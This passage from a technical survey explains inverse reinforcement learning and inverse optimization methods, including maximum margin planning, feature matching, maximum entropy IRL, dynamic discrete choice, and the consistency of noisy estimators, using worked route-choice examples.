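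### A plan as the output

A mobile robot often has one program that describes the terrain and another that plans a low-cost path across it. Engineers usually set the cost of a metre of grass relative to a metre of road by trial and error. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned these costs from example paths by treating the whole path as a structured output. Their formulation covers any Markov decision process, with the occupancy measure as the output.

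The hinge loss is a maximum of linear functions of θ, so it is convex but has kinks. At any θ, the slope of a function that attains the maximum is a *subgradient*, which serves in place of a gradient. Here it is y − x\*, where x\* minimizes θᵀx − Δ(y, x), and each training step of size α is

θ ← θ − α(y − x\* + λθ).

For a robot crossing a map of square cells, one step goes as follows:

1. Compute the cost of every cell from its features and the current weights.
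2. Give a discount to every cell off the demonstrated path.
3. Run an ordinary planner, such as the A\* search algorithm, on the discounted map to get x\*.
4. Raise the weight of each feature that x\* contains more of than the demonstrated path, and lower the weight of each feature that it contains less of.
5. Shrink all the weights slightly, and set any that have become negative to zero.

The discounts make it harder for the planner to recover the demonstrated path. If the planner still returns that path, the path beats the alternatives by the required margin. After training, the robot plans without the discounts.

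This example uses one trip on route B, with a margin of 1 for any wrong route, α = 0.01 and no shrinking. At θ = (0, 0), the discounted costs of A, B and C are −1, 0 and −1. If the planner picks A, then x\* − y = (10, −4) and the weights become (0.1, −0.04), which step 5 corrects to (0.1, 0). The discounted costs are now 2, 2 and 1.8, so the planner picks C, and the weights become (0.18, 0) after the same correction. The discounted costs are then 4.4, 3.6 and 4.04, so B has the lowest and the loss is zero.

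A small constant step size brings the weights near the minimum quickly, but they may keep moving around it. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the weights converge to the minimum, but slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also consider maps that arrive one at a time. If some weight vector meets every margin, the total loss over n maps grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, so the average loss per map goes to zero.

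"Maximum Margin Planning" reports tests on satellite images. After training on one example path along a road, the planner followed roads elsewhere, and after training on one path through trees, it stayed under cover. The paper also used laser readings taken from a helicopter to compare the method with a classifier that predicted the next step from local features. The classifier was right 70 to 85 percent of the time, but its paths matched the examples poorly. Costs that a trainer had assigned by labelling regions of the map also did worse than the method. Most of these results are pictures of paths, which illustrate the idea but provide limited measurement of how well it works.

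### When no option has a majority

For the 80/10/10 data of the route example, the suboptimality loss was lowest at θ = (0, 0). With a margin of 1 for any wrong route and no penalty on length, (0, 0) has a loss of 1 on every trip. The average loss is lowest at θ = (0.136, 0.091), where A and C both cost 4.09 and B costs 3.09. Trips on B have no loss and trips on A or C have a loss of 2, so the average is 0.4. Under this estimate, B is strictly better than the other routes, despite the trips on C.

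The estimate also values an hour at 90 dollars, but this figure is not very reliable. The trips on B imply only that an hour is worth at least 24 dollars. The margin determines the exact figure by placing A and C at the same distance from B. The estimate would be the same if B's share were 60 percent or 98 percent, as long as some trips used A and some used C. Probabilistic models, by contrast, use these frequencies.

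Now suppose the traveller takes B on 40 trips, A on 30 and C on 30. The average loss at (0.136, 0.091) rises to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is worse than the loss of 1 at (0, 0). No other weights do better. Take any objective, let p be the share of trips on the route it makes cheapest, and let m be that route's lead over the runner-up. The loss is at least 1 − m on those trips and at least 1 + m on all others, so the average is at least

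p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 + m) = 1 + m(1 − 2p).

If p is at most one half, this is never below 1, so the trivial objective is a minimizer. With the 40/30/30 data it is the only one. More trips in the same proportions would not help, even though B is the most common choice and the best prediction. Multiclass hinge losses are known to be inconsistent in this way when no option has a majority.

Long outputs often violate this condition. Suppose a road forks and rejoins 20 times, and a driver independently takes the usual branch 95 percent of the time. The driver then takes the usual branch at all 20 forks on only 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, of trips. With a margin of 1 for any wrong path, the trivial objective minimizes the average loss. A margin that counts wrong branches avoids this. If costs also add up over branches, the loss splits into 20 separate two-way choices, and the usual branch has a 95 percent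 majority in each. This is a good reason to let the margin grow with the number of errors, as Taskar and colleagues did.

### Matching features without finding the reward

Someone who only wants a machine to perform as well as a demonstrator may not need the right reward at all. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a known list of k features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w is an unknown weight vector whose absolute values sum to at most one. For any policy π, let μ(π) be its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. The policy's return is then w·μ(π). If μ(π) is within ε of the demonstrator's μ_E, the returns differ by

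|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every allowed w, so it holds for the true one, whichever it is.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, then finds the weights, of length at most one, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. At the end, either a designer picks a policy from the collection, or the algorithm chooses one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the demonstrator's. The weights need not resemble the true reward. The alignment essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares them to a classifier that separates the demonstrator from its imitators.

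This approach can handle the demonstrator that always stays put, for which Ng and Russell's program had no useful reward. If the features in the two-state process indicate the current state, and the process starts in each state half the time, the demonstrator has feature expectations (5, 5). A policy that heads for state 1 and stays there has (9.5, 0.5), one that heads for state 2 and stays there has (0.5, 9.5), and an even mixture of the two has (5, 5). The mixture therefore earns the same reward as the demonstrator under any state reward, although it behaves differently.

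The guarantee covers only rewards built from the chosen features. If the demonstrator stays put because each move is penalized by 1, the mixture loses 0.5 on average while the demonstrator loses nothing. Abbeel and Ng prove that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the part of the reward that the features do not capture. They also bound the number of demonstrations needed by 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ), where δ is the failure probability. This bound does not depend on the number of states.

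In a grid of 128 × 128 cells with 64 features, a few demonstrated trajectories were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance, far fewer than direct copying of actions required. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. When the demonstrator tried to hit other cars, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy. When the demonstrator avoided collisions, the figures were 0 and 0.0001. The researchers had not specified a true reward for these styles and picked each policy by inspection, so the test measures how closely the learned driving resembled the demonstrations, not how well it performed.

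Ratliff and colleagues also note that feature matching was designed for demonstrations in a single decision process, whereas their method combines many maps and applies the learned costs to new ones. Applying costs to new maps requires a usable cost function, which feature matching is not guaranteed to produce.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Matching a poor demonstrator produces a poor policy. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the analyst knows the sign of each feature's effect. They define the features so that more is always better, and the unknown weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The learner then chooses a mixture of policies ψ to solve

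v\* = max over ψ of min over w of { w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E }.

This is a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the weights that make the learner perform worst relative to the demonstrator. The value v\* is never negative, because the learner can always match the demonstrator. When v\* is positive, the learner does better than the demonstrator under every allowed reward.

The 80/10/10 traveller averages 21.8 minutes and 3.5 dollars per trip. A learner told only that shorter and cheaper trips are better can take B on 83.6 percent of trips and A on the rest, which averages 21.64 minutes and 3.34 dollars. By never taking C, it saves about 0.16 minutes and 0.16 dollars per trip, which is an improvement whatever the traveller's time is worth.

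The algorithm solves the game in rounds, starting with equal weights. In each round, it finds the optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. After the last round, it mixes all the policies equally. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

Syed and Schapire compared feature matching with the game algorithm in a driving simulator. A fast, careless demonstrator had 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, and the game algorithm cut it to 0.5 at the same speed. A second demonstrator, who drove slowly and tried to crash, had 2.23 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate too, but the game algorithm drove at medium speed and had no collisions. It produced the same reported speed and collision rate with no demonstrator,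 so the improvement came from knowing that collisions are bad, and the demonstration apparently added nothing. If the analyst is unsure whether each feature is good or bad and includes each one together with its negative, v\* is zero and the learner goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, turned the game into a single linear program. Its variables are the occupancy measure and a number B. The occupancy measure must satisfy the usual constraints, and B cannot exceed the learner's advantage over the demonstrator on any feature. The program maximizes B. Dividing each state-action frequency by the total for its state gives a single ordinary policy, possibly randomized, instead of a mixture of policies. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, solving the program took 11 seconds, compared with 1,402 seconds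 for the faster of two standard versions of the game algorithm.

The linear program was faster than the game algorithm but gave worse policies when the demonstrator was far from optimal. In a driving test with 10,000 random weightings of speed, collisions and staying on the road, a fast but careless demonstrator had an average return of 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear program and 9.83 for the game algorithm. Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the demonstrator, the linear program chooses poorly among them because its objective depends only on the smallest advantage.

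## Probabilistic models of imperfect choice, 2007 to 2010

Margin methods make little use of how often a demonstrator picks each option, and they can return the trivial objective when no option has a majority. Between 2007 and 2010, machine learning researchers tried another answer to noise. They assumed that the demonstrator picks better options more often but may pick any of them. The usual formula is the *softmax*, which gives each feasible decision x the probability

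P(x) = exp(−θᵀx) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−θᵀx′) over all feasible x′.

A route whose cost is 1 lower than another's is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be chosen. No route has probability zero, so a trip on route C is now unlikely rather than impossible.

### A distribution over rewards

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied the softmax to single actions. In their model, a demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses the analyst's confidence that the demonstrator chooses well. They multiplied this likelihood by a prior over rewards to get a posterior distribution. Instead of selecting one reward, the posterior weighs every reward by how well it explains the actions.

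In the two-state process with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the demonstrator stays in state 1 and moves there from state 2. If r(1) ≥ r(2), each demonstrated action has a higher Q\* than its alternative by 0.9(r(1) − r(2)). Under the zero reward, both actions are equally likely, so ten demonstrated actions have a probability of 1 in 1,024. Under the reward (1, −1), their probability is 0.22, more than 200 times higher. The demonstrations themselves now count against the trivial zero reward. But scaling up the reward (1, −1) always improves the fit, so the prior has to limit the reward's size, as the bound R did in Ng and Russell's program.

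Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's program returns the most probable reward in this model if the prior is Laplace, which makes rewards near zero more probable, and the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. Their algorithm instead draws samples from the posterior and returns the mean. They also show that if the analyst needs a single policy, the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward has the best average value over the posterior, because a policy's value is linear in the reward.

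### Maximum entropy as the dual of feature matching

Many policies usually satisfy Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which gives no rule for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the distribution over decisions that has the highest *entropy* among all those that match the demonstrator's average features. Entropy, −Σ P(x) log P(x), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other matching distribution would favour some decisions for reasons that the averages do not support.

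Let x̄ be the average of the observed decisions. The problem is to

maximize −Σ P(x) log P(x) subject to Σ P(x)x = x̄ and Σ P(x) = 1.

Attach multipliers θ to the first constraint and η to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(x) to zero:

−log P(x) − 1 − θᵀx − η = 0.

So P(x) is proportional to exp(−θᵀx). The softmax comes out of the derivation without anyone having assumed it, and the objective vector consists of the multipliers on the feature constraints. Substituting this form back leaves the dual problem, which is to minimize

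ℓ(θ) = θᵀx̄ + log Z(θ).

This is the average of −log P(x) over the observed decisions, so maximizing entropy subject to feature matching gives the same θ as maximum likelihood. The function is convex, and its gradient is x̄ − Σ P(x)x, the observed features minus the expected ones, so the two are equal at the minimum.

For a single observation y, the loss is θᵀy + log Z(θ). This is the suboptimality loss with the exact minimum of θᵀx replaced by a *soft minimum*, −log Z(θ), which is lower by at most the logarithm of the number of feasible decisions. With three routes and θ = 0, the suboptimality loss is zero, whereas this loss is log 3, or about 1.10. In each training step, maximum entropy compares the demonstrated path with an average over all paths, whereas maximum margin planning compares it with one competing path.

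### What the length of θ means

In the 80/10/10 data, B is eight times as common as A and eight times as common as C. The softmax reproduces these shares if A and C each cost ln 8, or 2.08, more than B:

10θ₁ − 4θ₂ = 2.08 and 8θ₁ − θ₂ = 2.08.

The solution is θ = (0.284, 0.189), where the average loss is 0.64. The table compares this with the margin estimate for three sets of trips.

| Trips on B, A and C | Softmax estimate | Value of an hour (softmax) | Margin estimate |
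|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 10, 10 | (0.284, 0.189) | 90 dollars | (0.136, 0.091) |
| 40, 30, 30 | (0.039, 0.026) | 90 dollars | (0, 0) |
| 80, 15, 5 | (0.428, 0.652) | 39 dollars | (0.136, 0.091) |

With 40/30/30 data, the softmax estimate still makes B the best route, where the margin method failed. The last row shows that the less common choices are informative too. A traveller who takes A three times as often as C is more careful with money than one who takes them equally often, so the softmax estimate of the value of an hour falls from 90 dollars to 39, while the margin estimate stays the same.

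The first two travellers make the same trade-off between minutes and dollars, but the second traveller's θ is about a seventh as long. Under the softmax, the length of θ measures how reliably the traveller picks the best route. Doubling (0.284, 0.189) would raise the odds of B over A from 8:1 to 64:1. Fixing the length at one was harmless for exact choices, but here it assumes a particular level of reliability unless the model has a separate noise parameter. If (0.284, 0.189) is rescaled to length one, the model predicts B on 99.6 percent of trips.

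If every observed trip takes B, θ has no finite estimate. Along any direction in which B is strictly cheapest, making θ longer raises the probability of B, and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. The data then only confine θ to the same cone as before. Adding a prior or a penalty on length gives a finite estimate, but the analyst's choice of prior or penalty then determines how reliably the traveller appears to choose the cheapest option.

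If the traveller chooses by softmax, and the choices differ enough between contexts to distinguish one θ from another, the estimate of θ is consistent in both direction and length. Otherwise it approaches the θ whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, and that θ may rank the options incorrectly. Suppose the traveller takes C on 80 trips and A and B on 10 each. No nonnegative weights make C the most likely route, and the best nonnegative fit is (0, 0). A probabilistic model can therefore still return the trivial objective, although here that result is a sign that minutes and dollars do not explain the choices.

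### Whole paths, and the taxis of Pittsburgh

When each action has only one possible outcome, a model can treat a whole path as one decision and give it a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Such a model is a *conditional random field*, which gives each structured output a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, given the input. Taskar and colleagues had compared margin training with a conditional random field on handwritten words. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) point out that the sequence of decisions in the path model depends on the features of the whole network, whereas recognition models usually tie each label to nearby observations.

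A city has far too many paths to add up one by one, but rewards accumulate step by step, so a recursion will do. Set Z = 1 at the destination and work backwards with

Z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The probability of taking a in s is that action's term divided by Z(s). A forward pass then spreads the trips over the network according to these probabilities, which gives the expected number of visits to each road, and so the expected features for the gradient.

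The action-by-action model of Ramachandran and Amir can give different predictions from the path model. Suppose three equally good paths lead to the destination, one by a first road and two that share a second road before dividing. The path model gives each path a third of the trips. The action model gives each road half, so the paths get 50, 25 and 25 percent. Researchers on conditional random fields call this effect *label bias*. Ziebart and colleagues treat it as a defect, but whether it is one depends on how different the last two paths are. If they are two lanes of one street, 50/25/25 is the better prediction. The path model has the opposite weakness. If two lanes of route B are counted as separate routes, the model's forecast for B rises from 80 to 89 percent, although nothing has changed for the traveller.

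Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose positions they recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They represented the road network with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions as actions. They discarded roughly 30 percent of about 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. To save time, they fitted the model to a limited class of reasonably good paths. Each method predicted the route from a trip's origin and destination.

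| Method | Average distance shared with the true route | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-by-action softmax | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Lowest-cost route under the action model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

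The differences were statistically significant, but most of the gain over maximum margin planning came from using any probabilistic model. The path model's further advantage was about 1 to 1.5 points of distance. The advantage is clearer in the log probabilities. If these are natural logarithms, the path model made a typical test route nearly three times as likely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as predicting nearly 80 percent of paths correctly, but that figure is the shared distance, and the model closely matched only 53 percent of trips. Ziebart and colleagues reported in 2009 that adding the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion raised the two figures to 82.6 and 61.0 percent. Models that predicted the next turn from past frequencies and the destination scored about 62 and 30 percent on the same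 measures.

### Uncertain outcomes and causal entropy

The path model goes wrong when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a driver can take a main road, with a reward of −3, or head for a bridge that is open half the time. The bridge route has a reward of 0 if the bridge is open and −10 if it is closed, which averages −5, so the main road is better. The 2008 paper's approximation for such cases multiplies the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of its chance events. The main road gets a weight of e⁻³, or 0.05, and the bridge gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰, or 0.50. The model predicts that 91 percent of drivers head for the bridge, as if they could largely decide whether it is open.

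Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this error by changing which entropy they maximize. *Causal entropy* adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the demonstrator has seen by then. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, explain the word "causal" in the same way: an action may depend on past states but not on future ones. With discounting, the solution satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

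Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)
V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equation. The model now takes a plain average over chance outcomes, so Q is −5 for the bridge and −3 for the main road, and the predicted share of drivers taking the bridge is only 12 percent. The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected ones. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the equations reproduce the 2008 path probabilities.

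Ziebart and colleagues compared the two treatments of chance in a game where three agents chased or avoided each other on a 4 × 4 grid and their moves sometimes failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better across six versions of the game.

### The economists' version

In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled how a manager decides when to replace bus engines. His approach, *dynamic discrete choice*, assumes that the manager always makes the best choice, but that each action a has a shock ε(a) that the manager sees and the analyst does not. The manager picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, shifted to make the mean zero. Without the shift, the probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)).

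Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves step by step that this model and maximum causal entropy are the same. The probability that every Q(s, a) + ε(a) is below z is a product over actions:

Πₐ exp(−exp(Q(s, a) − z)) = exp(−exp(−z) Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))).

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)). The expected value of the best action is therefore the soft Bellman V(s), and a similar integral gives the softmax for the probability that a is best. The two models have the same Q and the same policy, so observing states and actions cannot distinguish them. Their algorithms are also similar. Rust's nested fixed-point method solves the soft Bellman equation for a trial parameter vector, updates the vector to raise the likelihood, and repeats.

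The models still imply different losses from the uncommon choices. Under the estimate (0.284, 0.189), A and C each cost the traveller 11 dollars more than B in time and money combined. If the traveller chose them by mistake, the 20 such choices in 100 trips lost 220 dollars in total, but if the traveller had good reasons that the analyst could not see, they lost nothing. Whether the traveller would benefit from a route recommendation depends partly on which explanation is right, and the analyst cannot tell from the trips alone.

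Economists also understood that if the shocks have scale σ, the choice probabilities depend only on Q/σ, so multiplying all rewards and σ by ten does not change them. They usually set σ to one, which makes every coefficient a ratio of preference to noise. A larger weight on minutes may mean that a traveller cares more about time or just that the traveller is more consistent, so only ratios of weights are safe to compare between people. In money, the scale of the noise is 1/θ₂, or about 5 dollars for the 80/10/10 traveller and 38 dollars for the 40/30/30 traveller.

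On identification, economists had results before the maximum entropy papers appeared. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + log π(a|s).

The formula for exact choices had −λ(s, a) in place of the last term, and λ could be any nonnegative number for an action the demonstrator never took. Under the softmax, choice frequencies determine that term, which removes much of the ambiguity and leaves only V free. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with the precise result that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by a shaping reward.

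The usual remedy in economics is to fix the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state process stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and leaves state 2 with probability 0.9. If the analyst sets the reward for moving to zero in both states, staying is worth 1.16 in state 1 and −1.16 in state 2. If staying is set to zero instead, moving is worth −22 in state 1 and 22 in state 2. Both rewards reproduce the behaviour exactly, but their predictions differ if the exit from state 2 is blocked, so that trying to move leaves the demonstrator there. The first reward predicts that the demonstrator in state 2 tries to move 76 percent of the time, and the second predicts practically every time.

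Kang calls the anchor a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor leads to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Both are right, but the second point matters more to an analyst who wants to use the reward in a new environment.

### When errors are systematic

The softmax assumes that large mistakes are rarer than small ones and that mistakes are independent across choices. Real mistakes often have a persistent cause. Suppose a traveller has weights (1, 1), and so values an hour at 60 dollars, but wrongly believes that B takes 27 minutes instead of 20. The traveller sees costs of 30, 31 and 31 and chooses by softmax, taking A on 58 percent of trips and each of the others on 21 percent. An analyst who uses the true times fits these shares perfectly with θ = (0.045,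 0.364) and concludes that the traveller values an hour at 7.50 dollars. Observing more trips makes the analyst more confident in this wrong value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns more generally that a misspecified reward model can bias the estimates and invalidate predictions of counterfactual values.

One reply is that the softmax can be justified even if it does not describe how people err. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that, among predictors that know only the dynamics and the average features, the maximum causal entropy model has the smallest worst-case log loss over all demonstrators with those averages. Matching the averages also guarantees the same return as the demonstrator's under any reward linear in the features, whatever caused the demonstrator's errors. These guarantees are useful for prediction and imitation,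 but not for estimating the traveller's value of time, which is wrong by a factor of eight in the example even though the forecasts are perfect.

Tests with other kinds of error are somewhat reassuring. In the grid game, the agents planned optimally over a horizon drawn at random. Ziebart and colleagues also simulated a mechanic who tests and replaces car parts, adding Gaussian noise to the value of each action. Their model predicted the mechanic's next step better than past frequencies did, even with a tenth of the training data. In a helicopter simulator, they added noise to the actions of a good hovering controller and learned a cost function from these demonstrations. Measured by the true cost, the best controller for the learned function did at least as well as the demonstrations, while the controller from maximum margin planning did poorly.

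These experiments measured prediction or control, but Ramachandran and Amir also measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one. One of their demonstrators was a learning program that they stopped before it had found the best policy. Another planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, which is a systematic error. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean was substantially closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method. That method was easy to beat here because it assumes the demonstrator makes no errors.

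A different response is to model the source of the error. Economists can replace the Gumbel shocks with normal ones or let shocks persist from one period to the next, though both take considerably more computation. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, drop the softmax. They assume an exactly optimal demonstrator in a system with random disturbances, and prove that their estimates become consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour as data grow. Neither change would account for the traveller's false belief about route B. To do that, the analyst has to estimate the belief. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what professional tennis players believed about their chances when serving. This was possible because the study took the servers' reward as known, with one for winning the game and zero for losing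 it. The traveller's analyst doesn't know the value the traveller places on time, and the same trips fit a false belief combined with one value of time and a true belief combined with another.

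## Noisy decisions in operations research, 2011 to 2019

Ahuja and Orlin's method looks for an objective that makes a single decision exactly optimal. From 2011, operations researchers extended inverse optimization to many decisions made in different contexts, none of which had to be optimal. Most of the new methods took a condition that every optimal decision satisfies, measured how badly each observed decision violated it, and chose the objective with the smallest total violation. Unlike the probabilistic models of imperfect choice, they did not describe how errors arise. Minimizing violations kept the inverse problem convex, so standard solvers could handle it. But Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that two of these convex methods can converge to the wrong objective, even with unlimited data.

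### Four ways to relax optimality

Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011) used the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which extend complementary slackness from linear to convex problems. If the forward problem is to minimize f(x, θ) subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0, a feasible decision y is optimal when some multipliers λⱼ ≥ 0 satisfy

∇f(y, θ) + Σ λⱼ∇gⱼ(y) = 0 and λⱼgⱼ(y) = 0 for every j.

The left equation means that the constraints exactly balance the objective's pull on the decision, and the right one is complementary slackness. A noisy decision usually violates at least one of them. The *KKT loss* is the total size of these violations, using the multipliers that make the total smallest.

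Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2015) used a *variational inequality*. A decision y is optimal if no feasible x lies downhill from it, so their loss is the steepest apparent saving,

max over feasible x of ∇f(y, θ)ᵀ(y − x).

In a 2014 work on cancer therapy, Timothy Chan and co-authors used the *duality gap* θᵀy − bᵀλ, where λ is any feasible solution of the dual. When λ is optimal, the gap equals the suboptimality loss.

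Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015), were concerned that an objective fitted to imperfect data would predict new decisions poorly. They also used the suboptimality loss, but minimized it under the worst-case distribution of decisions within a chosen distance of the observed one. They interpreted this as a form of regularization.

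For linear objectives these losses largely coincide. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu note that the variational inequality loss equals the suboptimality loss, θᵀy − min θᵀx, because the gradient of θᵀx is θ everywhere. The KKT loss also equals the suboptimality loss for feasible decisions if the analyst enforces the balance equation exactly and adds up the remaining violations. The robust version does too when the chosen distance is zero and the analyst minimizes a plain average. For curved objectives the losses differ, and the variational inequality loss is at least as large as the suboptimality loss because the saving estimated from the slope at y is never less than the true saving.

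Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the expected loss on new data exceeds the average loss on N observations by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√N. The robust method has a similar guarantee. Both results bound how poorly the estimate performs under the chosen loss, but neither implies that the estimate is close to the true θ.

### The average trip is inside the triangle

When all observations share one linear forward problem, the average suboptimality loss depends only on the average decision ȳ:

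average of (θᵀy − min θᵀx) = θᵀȳ − min θᵀx.

In the route example, the 80/10/10 traveller averages 21.8 minutes and 3.5 dollars, a point inside the triangle with corners A, B and C. A small enough move in any direction from an interior point stays in the triangle, so under any nonzero linear objective some nearby mixture of routes has a lower objective value. An interior point is therefore optimal only under the objective (0, 0). The same is true for any set of trips that uses all three routes. Every decision that is optimal under a nonzero linear objective lies on the boundary of the feasible set, and errors move the average inwards.

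Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, also list this degeneracy among the defects of the suboptimality loss, and avoid it by adding a curved term to the forward problem. Normalizing is simpler. If the analyst requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, routes A, B and C cost 30θ₁, 4 + 16θ₁ and 3 + 25θ₁, and A and B tie at θ₁ = 2/7. Suppose a share c of the trips take C and the rest take B.

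- If θ₁ is at least 2/7, B is cheapest and the average loss is c(9θ₁ − 1), which rises with θ₁.
- If θ₁ is below 2/7, A is cheapest and the average loss is (1 − c)(4 − 14θ₁) + c(3 − 5θ₁), which falls as θ₁ rises.

The minimum is therefore at 2/7 for any positive c. With no trips on C, every θ₁ from 2/7 to 1 fits perfectly. Even one trip on C in a million selects the lowest of these values, which puts an hour at 24 dollars and makes the traveller indifferent between A and B. Adding trips on A does not change the estimate, so the 80/10/10 data also give 2/7. Normalization excludes the zero objective, but the estimate still doesn't predict that the traveller prefers B.

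Chan, Mahmood and Zhu describe a proposal by Shahmoradi and Lee to minimize a quantile of the losses instead of their average, which can weaken the influence of rare trips. At the 80 percent quantile, the 80/10/10 data have zero loss for every θ₁ from 2/7 to 1. The trips on C then no longer determine the estimate, but all values in that range fit equally well.

### Estimates that converge to the wrong value

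Trips at a single toll cannot determine θ, so the route data alone do not show that the suboptimality loss is inconsistent. Aswani and colleagues constructed a case in which the data determine θ but the convex methods still estimate it incorrectly.

A demonstrator picks x between 0 and 10 to minimize x² − (θ + u)x. The best choice is (θ + u)/2, capped at 10. The true θ is 10, and the context u is 0 or 20 with equal probability, so the best decisions are 5 and 10. Each recorded decision is too high or too low by 1, again with equal probability. The analyst knows that θ is between 0 and 10, and sees 4 or 6 when u = 0 and 9 or 11 when u = 20.

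As the observations accumulate, the variational inequality estimate converges to 9.84 and the KKT estimate to 6.59. With only the observations at u = 0, both methods would give 10. The error comes from the observations at u = 20, where the best decision is 10 for every allowed θ. These observations contain no information about θ, but they still affect both losses. When the record is 9, the demonstrator appears to have stopped short of the limit despite a strong incentive to reach it. The incentive grows with θ, so a lower θ reduces the loss. In the variational inequality method, a record of 11 has no loss once θ is above 2, so it does not offset the effect of the records of 9. In the KKT method, records of 9 and 11 both lower the estimate. The suboptimality loss has the same weakness. If the analyst takes its absolute value because 11 is infeasible, the estimate is 8.

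Aswani and colleagues conclude that the convex methods measure the wrong error. Noise affects the decision, but the methods' losses measure changes in the objective's value and violations of the constraints.

A varying toll produces the same effect in the route example. If route C is left out, the toll on B varies evenly between 0 and 12 dollars, and saving ten minutes is worth 8 dollars to the traveller (48 dollars an hour), the traveller takes B whenever the toll is below 8. With θ₂ fixed at 1, each wrong prediction has a suboptimality loss equal to the gap between the toll and the estimated worth of ten minutes. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives an estimate of 12 dollars times the share of trips recorded on B. With perfect records that share is two thirds, and the estimate is 8 dollars. If one record in ten names the wrong route, the share falls to 63.3 percent and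 the estimate to 7.60 dollars, or 45.60 an hour. More trips with the same error rate would not correct the estimate. The decision loss still gives an estimate of 8, because it is lowest when the prediction at each toll is the route recorded most often at that toll.

### When the decision loss is consistent

Aswani and colleagues proposed minimizing the average squared decision loss. They prove that the estimate converges to the true θ if three identifiability conditions hold, along with some technical ones such as bounded feasible sets:

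- Each record is the optimal decision plus noise that averages zero, has finite variance, and is independent of the context and the decision.
- Any other allowed θ would lead to different decisions in contexts that occur with positive probability.
- Under each allowed θ, the forward problem has a single optimal decision with probability one.

The central step of the proof is short. Because the noise averages zero and is independent of everything else, the expected squared loss at θ is

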